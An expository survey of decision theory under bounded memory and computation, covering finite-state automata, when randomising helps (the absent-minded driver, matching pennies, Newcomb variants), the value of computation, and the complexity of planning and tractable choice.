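An agent that forgets may have a reason to abandon its plan partway through, as in the puzzle of the absent-minded driver, who can't tell whether he has already passed a junction. Wilson proves that this doesn't happen in her model. Since the chance of stopping is the same in every period, every period looks the same to the agent, and the plan that was best at the start stays best. With a fixed deadline, the agent could sometimes infer how much time was left and might want to deviate from the plan.

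### When the world changes

An automaton that rarely leaves its extreme states is a poor choice if the right answer can change. Halpern and colleagues study an agent that repeatedly chooses between a safe action, which yields 0, and a risky one, which yields a gain when conditions are good and a loss when they are bad. Conditions switch between good and bad with a small probability each round. The agent receives a signal about the conditions only when it takes the risky action.

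They designed a simple automaton that does well on this problem, though they did not find the best one. In state 0 it plays safe, and with a fixed probability it explores by moving to state 1. In states 1 to N it takes the risk. A strongly favourable signal moves it up a state with one fixed probability, and a strongly unfavourable one moves it down a state with another. It ignores all other signals.

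As N grows, its average payoff approaches half the gain from a risky action in good times. Even an agent who always knew the current state of the world could earn no more, since times are good only half the time. The result requires the probability of a switch within N rounds to go to zero, because a longer line of states takes longer to descend after the world turns bad. Exploration must also be much more frequent than switches, or the agent would miss the good times. But it must become rare as N grows, because exploring at any fixed rate would keep losing money in bad times. Their statement of the theorem omits this last condition.

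Versions with only a few states do well in simulations. Halpern and colleagues set the gain and the loss to 1 and the probability of a switch to one in a thousand, and used the four signals from the earlier example. The most anyone could earn was 0.5 per round. A version with five states earned more than 0.4 and one with two states earned more than 0.15, while always taking the risk earns 0 on average.

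Halpern, Pass and Seeman's *I'm Doing as Well as I Can*, the original paper on these automata, compares the automaton with human choices from contests run by Erev, Ert and Roth. The contests invited researchers to predict how people choose between a safe and a risky option. The winning model has three modes. It sometimes tries the other action (exploration), usually repeats its last one (inertia), and after a surprising signal picks what looks best in a small sample of past observations (exploitation). The automaton has a similar structure, with a counterpart to each mode, but the paper claims a match with the experiments only "at a qualitative level".

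If the world changes often enough, extra memory doesn't improve decisions. *The Value of (Bounded) Memory in a Changing World* (Monte and Said, 2013) models an agent that tries to match a hidden condition. The condition flips with probability α each period, and the agent's signals are correct with probability q. If α is at least q(1 − q), an agent that remembers only the last signal does as well as one with unlimited memory. With signals that are 90% accurate, the threshold is a 9% chance of change per period.

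Just below the threshold, adding a third state can lower the payoff, and adding a fourth can raise it. Suppose the chance of change is 8% and the signals are again 90% accurate. By Monte and Said's formulas, the best two-state automaton earns 0.820 per period. A three-state automaton that moves one step at a time earns 0.819, and a four-state one earns 0.821. The middle state of the three delays the response to change without making the answers much more reliable. The third state does harm only if the agent has to use it. An agent that added states one at a time until the payoff stopped rising would stop at two and miss the small gain from four.

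### Memory in prediction and in games

In a related problem, an agent follows one of n experts each day and then sees how all of them did. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single expert. The standard method stores a score for every expert. Srinivas and colleagues proved in *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem* (2022) that an agent with room for only S scores has a regret of at least on the order of √(nT/S) after T days. Peng and Rubinstein, in *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023), gave a method that nearly matches this bound when the losses do not depend on the agent's choices. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, an agent with 10,000 experts and a million days has a regret of about 1,000 if it can store every score, and about 10,000 if it can store only 100.

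Memory matters more when an opponent sees the agent's past choices and sets the losses in response. Peng and Rubinstein show that, with n experts, the agent then needs room in memory for roughly √n of them to bring its average daily regret towards zero, and that this is also enough. For 10,000 experts, that is about 100.

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2025) compares a player's utility with and without perfect recall, which means remembering everything it has seen and done, and finds that the ratio has no upper limit in general. For example, suppose a player sees a card drawn at random from k cards, forgets it, and then earns 1 for naming it correctly. The player would always earn 1 with recall but earns only 1/k on average without it, so the ratio is k, which can be arbitrarily large. Recall adds nothing if the player is alone, nothing is random and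 no decision point looks like an earlier one, because the player can then choose its whole sequence of moves in advance.

### Are the biases rational?

In the abstract of the published version, *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014), Wilson writes that the optimal rule "rationalizes" confirmation bias and belief polarisation. The argument belongs to a wider approach called resource-rational analysis. Benthall and Lujan describe this approach in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) as including the cost of cognitive resources in the agent's utility function and then finding the best policy.

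Wilson proves that if a person has N memory states and expects a long series of signals, the biased rule is the best one available. The theorem doesn't show that people have three or five states for a question such as whether capital punishment deters crime, and a person with a notebook has far more. It also doesn't show that the rule suits a laboratory task with a handful of signals. Wilson accepts that a rule which is best in the long run may do badly in the short run, so a subject who uses it in a short experiment is at most following a habit that works well over a longer series.

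Almost any behaviour can be optimal if researchers choose the limit to fit the bias. Halpern and colleagues note that one can make an agent choose a particular N-state automaton by setting a suitable penalty for using states. They suggest that experiments could test such penalties and call for work on finding appropriate ones. To test a memory limit, an experimenter could estimate N in one task, for example from the level at which a subject's confidence stops rising, and then use the same N to predict order effects in another.

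Different limits can also produce the same bias. Halpern and Pass's agent stops reading to save effort, so it never responds to later evidence. Wilson's agent, by contrast, gives the most recent evidence too much weight once the series is long enough. An experiment with a long series of signals could therefore distinguish between the two explanations.

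## When does access to random bits improve a policy?

The best small automaton uses random numbers to decide when to leave an extreme state. This is surprising because a standard argument shows that choosing at random can't improve a decision. If an agent picks option i with probability rᵢ, and option i has an expected payoff of uᵢ, the agent's expected payoff is Σ rᵢuᵢ. This is an average of the options' expected payoffs, so it can't exceed the highest of them. For example, if one option earns 10 and another earns 6, choosing between them with a fair coin earns 8 on average.

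Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, gives a general version. A score V is convex if a mixture of two policies δ₁ and δ₂ never scores more than the weighted average of their separate scores:

V(rδ₁ + (1 − r)δ₂) ≤ rV(δ₁) + (1 − r)V(δ₂)

A score is convex if a mixture of options never scores higher than the probability-weighted average of those options' scores. Under any convex score, some deterministic option does at least as well as every mixture. Expected utility is convex because a mixture's expected utility always equals that average.

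The argument assumes that the agent has probabilities for the states of the world, and that these stay the same whether or not it randomises. It also assumes that every randomised policy is a mixture of deterministic policies the agent could carry out. The game theorist Harold Kuhn showed that this last assumption holds for an agent with perfect recall. Such an agent could toss all its coins in advance and follow the resulting plan without changing the probability of any outcome, but a forgetful agent may be unable to follow the plan.

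### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who must take the second motorway exit to get home. Getting home is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

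Without a coin, he can only exit at every opportunity, which earns 0, or always continue, which earns 1. Choosing between these plans by a coin toss before he leaves earns something in between. But suppose he tosses a new coin at each exit and continues with probability p. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

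This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. He then ends up in the dangerous area on a third of his trips, at home on two ninths and at the motel on four ninths.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a coin can help only if the agent is absent-minded, meaning that it can reach the same decision point twice on one path without being able to tell. If each decision point comes up at most once, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities chosen there, so some deterministic choice is best. This is why the card player in the previous section, who forgets the card before naming it, is right with probability 1/k with or without a coin. The driver uses the same p twice, so the expected payoff contains p² and is not linear. For any problem with absent-mindedness, some payoffs make a randomised policy strictly better than every deterministic one.

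### Should the driver reconsider at an exit?

Suppose the driver has no coin and plans to continue. When he comes to an exit, it seems equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving appears to be worth 2, more than the 1 he expects from his plan. Yet he always knew he would reach an exit, and his preferences have not changed.

The conflict remains if he has a coin. Let α be his probability of being at the first exit. If he can change p for the rest of the journey, his expected payoff is

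α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

Under the best plan, he reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so α is 0.6. The formula then peaks at p = 1/3, so he would want to abandon p = 2/3. The only policy he would not want to revise is p = 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 at the start of the journey.

*The Absent-Minded Driver* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) denies that there is a paradox. It argues that the driver controls only his action at the exit he is at, so he should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. Suppose he continues there with probability 2/3. He is then at the second exit with probability 0.4, and leaving there is worth 4, so leaving now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 on average. Continuing is worth 2 on average if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second, so its expected value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. He therefore has no reason to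 depart from the plan.

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, goes further and argues that a model of the problem should not let any decision point occur twice on one path. He replaces the driver with two agents, each equally likely to act first. Piccione and Rubinstein object that this game has an extra equilibrium, in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues, giving an expected payoff of 2 that the original driver cannot achieve. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they also ask why a driver who changes his mind now should not treat this as evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances.

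Wei Dai, in a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, suggests that the driver recalculate the policy that was best at the start of the journey and follow it, as UDT recommends. Several policies can pass Aumann and colleagues' test even when only one of them is best. Without a coin, neither of the driver's policies passes the test.

A commenter on the post says that double counting causes part of the temptation. If the driver recalculates α for each p he considers, his average payoff is (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which peaks at about p = 0.53. This average counts a journey twice if it reaches both exits, although the journey pays only once. If he instead divides the probability of each complete journey equally among the exits he reaches on it, his average payoff is again 4p − 3p².

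However, betting on beliefs formed by this division can lose money. Suppose a fair coin sends a driver down a road with one exit or a road with two, and he always continues. At any exit, he thinks each road is 50% likely, so he accepts a bet that wins $1.10 on the short road and loses $1 on the long one. If someone offers the bet at every exit, he loses $2 on the long road, and his average loss is 45 cents per trip. Schwarz (2015, *Lost memories and useless coins*) combines two ways of forming such beliefs with CDT and EDT and gets four different solutions.

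The dispute has little effect on how to rank programs. A designer who scores each program over whole journeys will choose p = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein accept that keeping to the original plan is the right rule, but they remain unsure how to reconcile that rule with maximising expected utility at the exit.

The choice of test matters more when someone has to search for a policy. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), under standard assumptions in complexity theory, policies that are stable when the agent can change only its current action are generally easier to find than policies that are stable when the change applies at every visit to the decision point. The two kinds of stability coincide when there is no absent-mindedness.

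### Coins in place of memory

The driver gains only 1/3 from his coin, but in other problems the gain can be arbitrarily large. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example. In one version, an agent moves between two rooms that look the same to it. The left button is correct in one room and the right button in the other. Pressing the correct button earns R and moves the agent to the other room, while pressing the wrong one loses R and leaves the agent where it is.

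An agent without memory that always presses the same button gains R at most once and then loses R every round. If R is 10, it ends 100 rounds with −980 at best. Choosing by a fair coin toss each round would earn it 0 on average. The advantage of randomizing grows without limit as R or the number of rounds increases. An agent that could remember its last button could alternate and earn up to 1,000.

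Icard gives an example in which randomizing helps a motorist who can't count his stops. The motorist will pass 35 stop signs, each with a 10% chance of being watched by a police officer, and a ticket for skipping a watched sign costs 20. Stopping K times costs 1.1^K, because wear on the car compounds. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip 3, at an expected cost of about 27.1. If the motorist can't count his stops, always stopping costs about 28.1, but skipping each sign with probability 0.1 lowers the expected cost to about 27.4. Randomizing therefore recovers about 70% of what he loses by not counting.

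Hellman and Cover's 1971 result that randomisation can save memory depends on the same effect. Icard illustrates it with a coin whose probability of heads is either 0.99 or 0.9. The best deterministic automaton with two states guesses 0.99 until it sees tails, then guesses 0.9 forever. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but only 57% after 200, and by 500 it is hardly better than chance. The best randomised automaton also switches to 0.9 on tails, but each later toss of heads has a 3% chance of switching it back to 0.99. After the first few dozen tosses, its accuracy stays at about 77%.

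The random number lets the automaton wait a long time without counting. Suppose tails comes up once in a million tosses under one hypothesis and once in ten thousand under the other. The best two-state automaton returns to its first guess after about 100,000 heads on average, and its long-run error is about 9%. A deterministic automaton with m states starts repeating its states after at most m heads in a row, so it either returns to its first guess within m heads or does not return before tails comes up. It would need about 100,000 states to wait that long by counting.

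Pigeons may use randomness in a similar way. In an experiment by Machado (1993), which Icard discusses, pigeons pecked a left or right key and earned more food the more evenly they produced all sequences of a given length. They learned to alternate keys for length 1 and to repeat LLRR for length 2. For length 3, the shortest perfect cycle is LLLRLRRR, and no pigeon learned it. Almost all of them instead produced sequences that statistical tests could not distinguish from coin tosses. A memory limit could explain this, but Icard acknowledges that the birds may just have failed to discover the cycle.

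### Opponents that can predict the agent

Random bits can also help an agent that forgets nothing, if an opponent knows its program. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. An opponent who can simulate a deterministic player wins every round, but wins only half the rounds on average against a player who tosses a fair coin.

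The convexity argument fails here because the opponent's move depends on how the player chooses. It also fails if the player scores policies by their worst case. Showing heads and showing tails each have a worst case of −1, but a fair mixture has a worst case of 0.

The experts problem gives a more general example. Suppose an agent has to predict 10,000 bits, and an opponent who knows its program sets each bit to the opposite of its prediction. A deterministic agent is wrong 10,000 times. The better of the two experts "always 0" and "always 1" is wrong at most 5,000 times, so the agent's regret is at least 5,000.

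A standard method called randomised weighting avoids this. It starts each of N experts with a weight of 1 and multiplies the weight by e^(−η·loss) after every round, where losses lie between 0 and 1. It follows an expert picked with probability proportional to its weight. If the agent's expected loss in a round is ℓ, the total weight shrinks to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value. The total also can't fall below the weight of the best expert, e^(−ηL\*), where L\* is that expert's total loss. After T rounds, these two facts give

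regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

With the best choice of η, the right side is √(T ln N / 2), so the expected regret over the 10,000 bits is at most 59. The bound holds even if the opponent knows the weights and all past choices, as long as it sets each bit before seeing the toss for that round.

A random choice can protect against unlucky inputs as well as opponents. Icard describes a restaurant owner who wants to estimate the number of different customers in a year without keeping a list. The owner picks a random rule that assigns every possible customer a number between 0 and 1, remembers only the lowest number so far, Z, and estimates 1/Z. The only random step is picking the rule at the start, so the method is a mixture of deterministic programs. Given probabilities for who will visit, some fixed rule would therefore do at least as well on average. Icard treats this as another case in which limited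 memory makes randomness useful, but the random choice is useful here because it protects against every possible sequence of customers.

Defenders of the convexity argument reply that a player should form probabilities for the opponent's next move and choose the best response. A player who thinks rock is slightly more likely than paper or scissors should always play paper. This can work against a weak opponent. In an experiment by Rapoport and Budescu (1992), a few participants did at least as well with simple patterns as they would have by playing at random, though others did worse. Choosing the best response this way does not work against an opponent who can predict the player's reasoning.

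### How many random bits are enough?

The only equilibrium of matching pennies repeated for n rounds requires each player to toss a fair coin every round, which uses n random bits. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, calculate what a player loses by using fewer. They measure randomness by entropy, so n fair tosses count as n bits. Against a strategy with entropy n(1 − ε), some deterministic opponent wins at least ε per round on average. A player with 900 bits for 1,000 rounds can therefore lose at least 100 in total.

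In each round, the opponent works out which of the player's moves is more likely and plays the best response to it. If the more likely move has probability q, the opponent gains 2q − 1 on average. This is at least 1 minus the entropy of the player's move in bits, so over the whole game the opponent expects to gain at least 1 for every bit of entropy missing from the player's moves. This result generalises a lemma in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011).

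Some repeated games need less randomness than this. Hubáček and colleagues also found games that have no deterministic equilibrium in a single round but have an exact equilibrium when repeated, with only a constant number of random bits per player. These games are not zero-sum, so one player's gain is not always the other's loss.

The opponent's calculation could take too long to be practical. A player can exploit this with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. A generator is secure if no polynomial-time program can distinguish its output from coin tosses. A polynomial-time opponent gains almost nothing against a secure generator, because predicting the next bit noticeably better than chance would be a way to distinguish its output from coin tosses.

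Secure generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and which nobody has proved to exist. Budinich and Fortnow showed that if polynomial-time players have far fewer than n random bits, matching pennies has an approximate equilibrium exactly when one-way functions exist. Hubáček and colleagues showed that without secure generators, players in other zero-sum games that require randomness also need a number of random bits that grows in proportion to n.

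Whether pseudorandom bits are good enough therefore depends on the opponent's resources as well as the player's.

### Predictors that punish randomising

A predictor who can't foresee how a coin will land may still foresee that the agent will toss it. In Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor leaves the closed box empty if she forecasts a random choice. If her forecasts are accurate, an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between one box and both earns $500 on average, while a deliberate one-boxer earns $1,000,000.

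Under the strict definition, this problem is unfair because two agents can both take one box and receive different payoffs if one of them tossed a coin first. But a predictor who can't foresee the toss needs some rule for agents that toss coins. It seems more reasonable to count the agent's probabilities as its output. Nozick's version is then fair if the penalty applies only when the probability q of one-boxing is strictly between 0 and 1. If the predictor also penalises an agent that tosses a coin and ignores the result, the problem is still unfair, because two agents with the same probabilities earn different amounts.

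Other rules that are fair in this wider sense have different best policies. If the predictor fills the box with probability q, where q is the agent's probability of one-boxing, the expected payoff is $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − q), so the best policy is to one-box with certainty. If she fills it whenever q is at least 1/2, the best policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns $1,000,500 on average.

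CDT can undervalue a coin when the agent faces a predictor. Arif Ahmed made this objection in *Dicing with Death* (2014), using a version of the Damascus puzzle in which the traveller must pay a small fee for the coin that Death can't predict. Suppose the traveller thinks Death is in Aleppo with probability x. CDT holds x fixed, so going to Damascus offers a survival chance of x, going to Aleppo offers 1 − x, and the coin offers 1/2. One of the cities is always at least as good as the coin, so CDT recommends not paying the fee, even though only travellers who buy the coin have any chance of surviving.

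This applies the convexity argument to a case where the traveller's way of choosing is evidence about the state. Some defenders of CDT respond to related cases by letting deliberation end in a "mixed" decision, divided between the options. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that these defenders miscalculate expected utility in many of these cases.

### Is a coin a substitute for another resource?

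Icard sets aside cases in which the state depends causally on the agent's choice or in which randomising is itself good or bad for the agent. He argues that in the remaining cases a rational agent has two reasons to randomise. The first is that it may run out of time to think when the best option it has found involves randomising. For example, a footballer taking a penalty can't work out what the goalkeeper expects, but choosing a side at random gives him an even chance of avoiding the dive. The second is limited memory, which is a reason to randomise even if deliberating takes no time or effort.

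The physicist E. T. Jaynes claimed that every randomised method has a better deterministic alternative that takes more thought. On this view, a coin only makes up for a shortage of some other resource. This is true of the forgetful agents above. With one bit of memory, the driver could always get home and earn 4, three times his average with the coin. Icard accepts that more memory would help these agents, but points out that some of them could not be improved in any other way. Among programs that fit in the available memory, the randomised program is still the best.

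Complexity theory supports Jaynes's view for running time. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program with access to random bits can solve in polynomial time with at most, say, a 1% chance of error on any input. Most researchers believe that BPP equals P, which would mean that any such problem can also be solved in polynomial time without random bits. They also expect random bits to make no essential difference for programs whose memory grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Such a program can reread its input and has room for a counter that grows with the input, whereas Hellman and Cover's automaton has a fixed number of states and sees each toss only once.

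Jaynes's claim fails against an opponent who can simulate any deterministic program the agent might run, because the opponent can reproduce whatever the agent computes with more thought or memory. The agent needs something the opponent can't know, such as the result of a coin flip or, if the opponent's computing power is limited, a secret seed.

The absent-minded driver cannot easily replace his coin with a seeded pseudorandom generator. If the generator restarted from the same seed at each exit, it would give the same answer both times, so he could never continue past the first exit and leave at the second. To give a fresh answer at the second exit, the generator has to store its position in the sequence, and a driver who could read that position would know which exit he had reached.

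## When is further computation worth its time, and how hard is the best policy to find?

Jaynes recommended thinking more instead of flipping a coin, but the result may not be worth the delay. Suppose an agent must choose between option A, which is worth 10, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 12 or 6. B is worth 9 on average, so if the agent chooses now, it should take A and get 10. If it first calculates B's value, it can take B when B is worth 12 and A otherwise, for an average of 11. The calculation is therefore worth doing only if the delay reduces the agent's payoff by less than 1.

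Horvitz's *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) defines the net value of computation as the increase in the expected utility of the agent's best action, minus the utility lost by computing. Horvitz was working with doctors on diagnostic software, where the losses include delay and the difficulty of following the program's reasoning. When delay is harmful, a rough method can be better than a complete analysis.

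The usual formula goes back to work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald in 1991. It values a computation c as if the agent will act immediately afterwards. In slightly simplified notation, the version in *Learning to select computations* (2017) is

VOC(c, b) = E[V(b′)] − V(b) − cost(c)

Here b is the agent's current beliefs, b′ is its beliefs after the computation, and V is the expected payoff of the option that looks best under those beliefs. A computation has value only if it might change the choice. If B were worth either 9.5 or 8.5, the agent would take A either way, so finding out which would be worth nothing.

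### Stopping too early

A simple rule is to perform the computation with the highest VOC and repeat until none has a positive value. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) calls this "VOC-greedy". The rule can fail when computations are valuable only together. Suppose A is again worth 10, while B is worth 14 if two hidden digits, each 0 or 1 at random, are the same and 4 if they differ. Finding each digit subtracts 0.5 from the payoff. Finding only one leaves B's average at 9, so the agent would still take A, and the formula gives a value of −0.5. Finding both raises the expected payoff from 10 to 12 before the 1 is subtracted. An agent following the greedy rule stops before finding the first digit and misses a net gain of 1.

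*Selecting Computations* (2012) explains that a rule that looks only one step ahead tends to stop too early, because it often takes several computations to change the decision. This one-step rule never stops too late, since whenever it continues, the best possible rule continues too. It is the best possible rule when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before.

An agent could evaluate sets of computations instead, but 20 possible computations form more than a million sets. As a compromise, the agent can use the "blinkered" approximation, planning several computations ahead but considering only one option at a time. It would then find both digits in the example, since both concern B. According to *Learning to select computations*, this approximation is more accurate than the greedy rule but much harder to use on large problems.

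The value of perfect information also limits how long an agent should deliberate. If each computation reduces the agent's utility by c, the best rule performs at most (value of perfect information)/c computations on average, because otherwise the agent would do better to act at once. In the first example, perfect information is worth 1, so an agent that loses 0.1 per computation should average no more than ten.

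These calculations cover a single decision, but computation done now can also reduce the computation needed for later decisions. *From Grind to Grasp* gives the example of a chess endgame table, which stores the results of positions with few pieces. If building a table takes 100 units of computation and consulting it saves 3 per game, the table has saved more than it took to build after 34 games, but a program that counts only the benefit to the current move would never build it.

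### Deciding how long to decide

Estimating the value of a computation also takes time. An agent that tries to justify this effort as well faces the regress that Ortega and colleagues describe, and the time it uses can outweigh the benefit of thinking. Suppose the calculation about option B takes time worth 0.5, and the agent spends time worth another 0.6 establishing that the calculation is worthwhile. The agent then ends up with 9.9 on average, less than if it had taken A without thinking.

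Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by leaving the choice of program to the designer. The program may follow a crude rule for when to stop computing, such as a fixed search depth in chess, without checking at each move whether the rule is a good one. Designers can also do some of the reasoning about computation in advance, so that the program only looks up the result.

An anytime algorithm makes such a rule easier to apply. It has an answer ready at every moment, and the answer tends to improve the longer the algorithm runs. Many chess programs work this way by searching one move ahead, then two, then three. If every position has 30 legal moves, the shallower searches together add only about 3% to the work of the deepest one.

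The designer can calculate the best stopping time beforehand from the algorithm's performance profile and the time penalty, and the program can then look it up in a table in almost no time. Because the profile is an average, the program will sometimes stop just before it would have found a much better solution.

*Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* (Bossaerts, 2026) discusses evidence that people facing a hard choice do not seem to decide beforehand how much effort to spend on it.

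### Planning when the state is visible or hidden

Leaving the work to a designer helps only if the designer can do it. The standard model of planning is the Markov decision problem. At each step, the agent sees the current state s and picks an action a. It receives a reward r(s, a), and the next state s′ occurs with a probability p(s′ | s, a) that depends only on s and a. The designer can find the best policy by working backwards from the end. With t steps left, the value of a state is

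Vₜ(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · Vₜ₋₁(s′)]

For 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, this takes about a billion multiplications, which a computer can do in seconds. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that these problems are P-complete. Most specialists believe that adding processors cannot make such problems dramatically faster to solve. Exact planning is practical when the designer can list all the states. But 40 yes-or-no features give over a trillion possible states, so the list may be too long.

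Planning becomes much harder if the agent gets only partial information about the state. The best action can then depend on everything it has observed. With 10 possible observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete if the number of steps is at most the number of states. If the agent observes nothing, the problem is NP-complete.

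They also showed that, if standard but unproven assumptions hold, some partially observed problems have a best policy that no program of reasonable size can carry out quickly, even if the designer had unlimited time to prepare it. This limits what the designer can achieve by ending the regress in advance. Any given machine still has a bounded-optimal program, but that program may have to follow a worse policy.

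Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that the problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, meaning that no program can always determine whether some policy succeeds with more than a given probability. Roughly, one can build a planning problem in which the agent must write out a complete run of a given program while random checks catch its mistakes. A plan with a high chance of success then exists only if the program halts. A designer therefore has no general method for certifying that a plan is the best one.

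If later rewards count for less, the exact question remains undecidable, but the designer can approximate the best value. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1 and counts for 10% less with every step. Rewards after the first 100 steps then add less than 0.0003 in total, so the designer can ignore them. This leaves a finite problem, though it may take far too long to solve.

### Planning for an agent that forgets

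To simplify the problem, a designer might consider only deterministic memoryless policies, which choose each action from the current observation alone. There are finitely many, so a program can check them all. But Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

A fast method for finding the best memoryless policy would also solve 3-SAT quickly. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". In the corresponding game, chance picks a clause and asks the agent for the values of its three variables, one at a time. The agent sees only the name of the current variable, and wins if at least one answer makes the clause true. Since it forgets the earlier questions, its policy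 gives each variable a fixed value. It wins every time exactly when these values satisfy all the clauses, so finding the best policy would show whether such values exist.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies games given as a complete tree of possible histories. With perfect recall, a program can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the tree. This is consistent with the PSPACE result because the tree for a partially observed problem can be exponentially larger than the problem's description. With imperfect recall, finding the best policy is NP-hard even for games as short as the one above.

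Absent-mindedness also makes the best policy hard to approximate. The expected payoff is a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities, and Tewolde and colleagues show that a game can represent any polynomial. If the payoff is p − p³, for example, the best p is 1/√3, an irrational number. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption, no general method can always get within a chosen error ε of the best payoff in time polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game. This holds even if the agent cannot tell any of its decision points apart and the game tree is only three moves deep.

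A more modest goal is to find a policy that passes Aumann and colleagues' test for the driver, meaning that the agent cannot gain by changing its action on a single occasion. Tewolde and colleagues show that these are the policies at which a method that makes small improvements stops. Such a policy may be much worse than the best one. Suppose an agent twice presses either a red or a blue button and cannot tell the first press from the second. Two red presses earn 1, two blue presses earn 10, and one of each earns nothing. Always pressing red passes the test, because changing one press would lower the payoff from 1 to 0.

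In practice, designers may have to accept this risk. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested several methods on 61 such problems. A commercial program that guarantees the best policy when it finishes did so only on tiny problems. Methods that look only for stable policies handled much larger ones. The fastest were versions of regret matching, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far. They were often orders of magnitude faster than standard methods that follow the slope of the payoff, and found policies at least as good.

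### Tractability and the expected-utility axioms

Many decisions at once can be hard even for an agent that forgets nothing. An investor who accepts or rejects each of 100 offers has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to consider, although the list of offers is short. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asks which utility functions such an agent could maximise in a reasonable time. The assumptions are:

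- The agent's choices come from a program whose running time is at most polynomial in the length of the menu's description.
- The agent must be able to choose from any menu of two lotteries, and from any menu that lets it make n separate decisions in any combination. There is no upper limit on n.
- The choices are "rational" if they maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function, which need not be what the agent really cares about.
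- P is not equal to NP, or a stronger assumption of the same kind holds.

Suppose first that the utility function treats all n decisions alike. Camara proves that the agent can maximise it in polynomial time only if it is a sum of separate terms:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

Such an agent behaves as if it makes each decision without considering the others. Economists call this narrow choice bracketing, and experimenters have often observed it in people. An investor who cares about total income can have a utility function of this form only if it is linear, which makes the investor indifferent to risk.

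The problem is hard because 3-SAT can be reduced to it. In the reduction, each clause is an equally likely state of the world, and each variable is a decision between "true" and "false". An option yields a payoff in the states whose clauses it satisfies. If the agent needs only one payoff in each state, its expected utility is the share of clauses satisfied, and maximising that share would solve 3-SAT.

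If the utility function does not treat all decisions alike, some may interact. In Camara's example, a consumer buys sunscreen and a winter coat and also decides where to live. She can plan both purchases for each possible location and then choose the location. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing and proves that a tractable, rational agent must choose as if it follows some method of this kind. The proof lets the program use advice prepared beforehand for each input length, and it needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The interactions must also be sparse, meaning that in a network linking every pair of interacting decisions, the largest fully connected group formed by merging linked decisions may grow only with the logarithm of n.

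An agent can do much worse under these restrictions if its real objective does not have the right form. Suppose an investor values a total income of x at √x and faces 100 decisions, with 102 equally likely states. In decision i, one option pays 1 only in state i, and the other pays 1 in states 101 and 102. An investor who brackets narrowly always takes the second option because it is twice as likely to pay. He receives 100 in two states and nothing in the rest, for an expected utility of 0.20.

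A greedy program makes the decisions in order, taking account of earlier choices but assuming that later ones will pay nothing. It takes the second option once. After that, another payment in states 101 and 102 would add less than a payment in a new state, so it takes the first option 99 times. It receives 1 in each of 101 states out of 102, so its expected utility is 0.99. With 10,000 decisions, the narrow bracketer's utility falls to 0.02, while the greedy program's is almost 1.

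Camara proves that, for a class of objectives that includes this one, no tractable rule that satisfies the expected-utility axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best payoff as n grows. This result again requires an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The greedy program always gets at least half of the best payoff, but it breaks the axioms because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones, which no continuous utility function can reproduce.

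The result is a good reason not to require a limited agent's choices to satisfy the axioms exactly. It does not justify inconsistency in general, since a program can break the axioms and still perform badly. An observer also could not easily detect intractable preferences from a few choices. Camara cites a 2011 result by Echenique, Golovin and Wierman that if any utility function fits a finite record of purchases by a consumer on a budget, so does one that is easy to maximise.

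### Interpreting a single signal

A decision can be intractable even with only two actions. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers an agent that receives a signal and knows the random process that produced it. For example, a regulator may know how a drug trial selects patients and how the laboratory processes their samples. To choose correctly, the regulator must work out how likely the observed result would be if the drug were safe, and how likely if it were unsafe. The states, actions and payoffs are fixed, and only the process and the signal vary.

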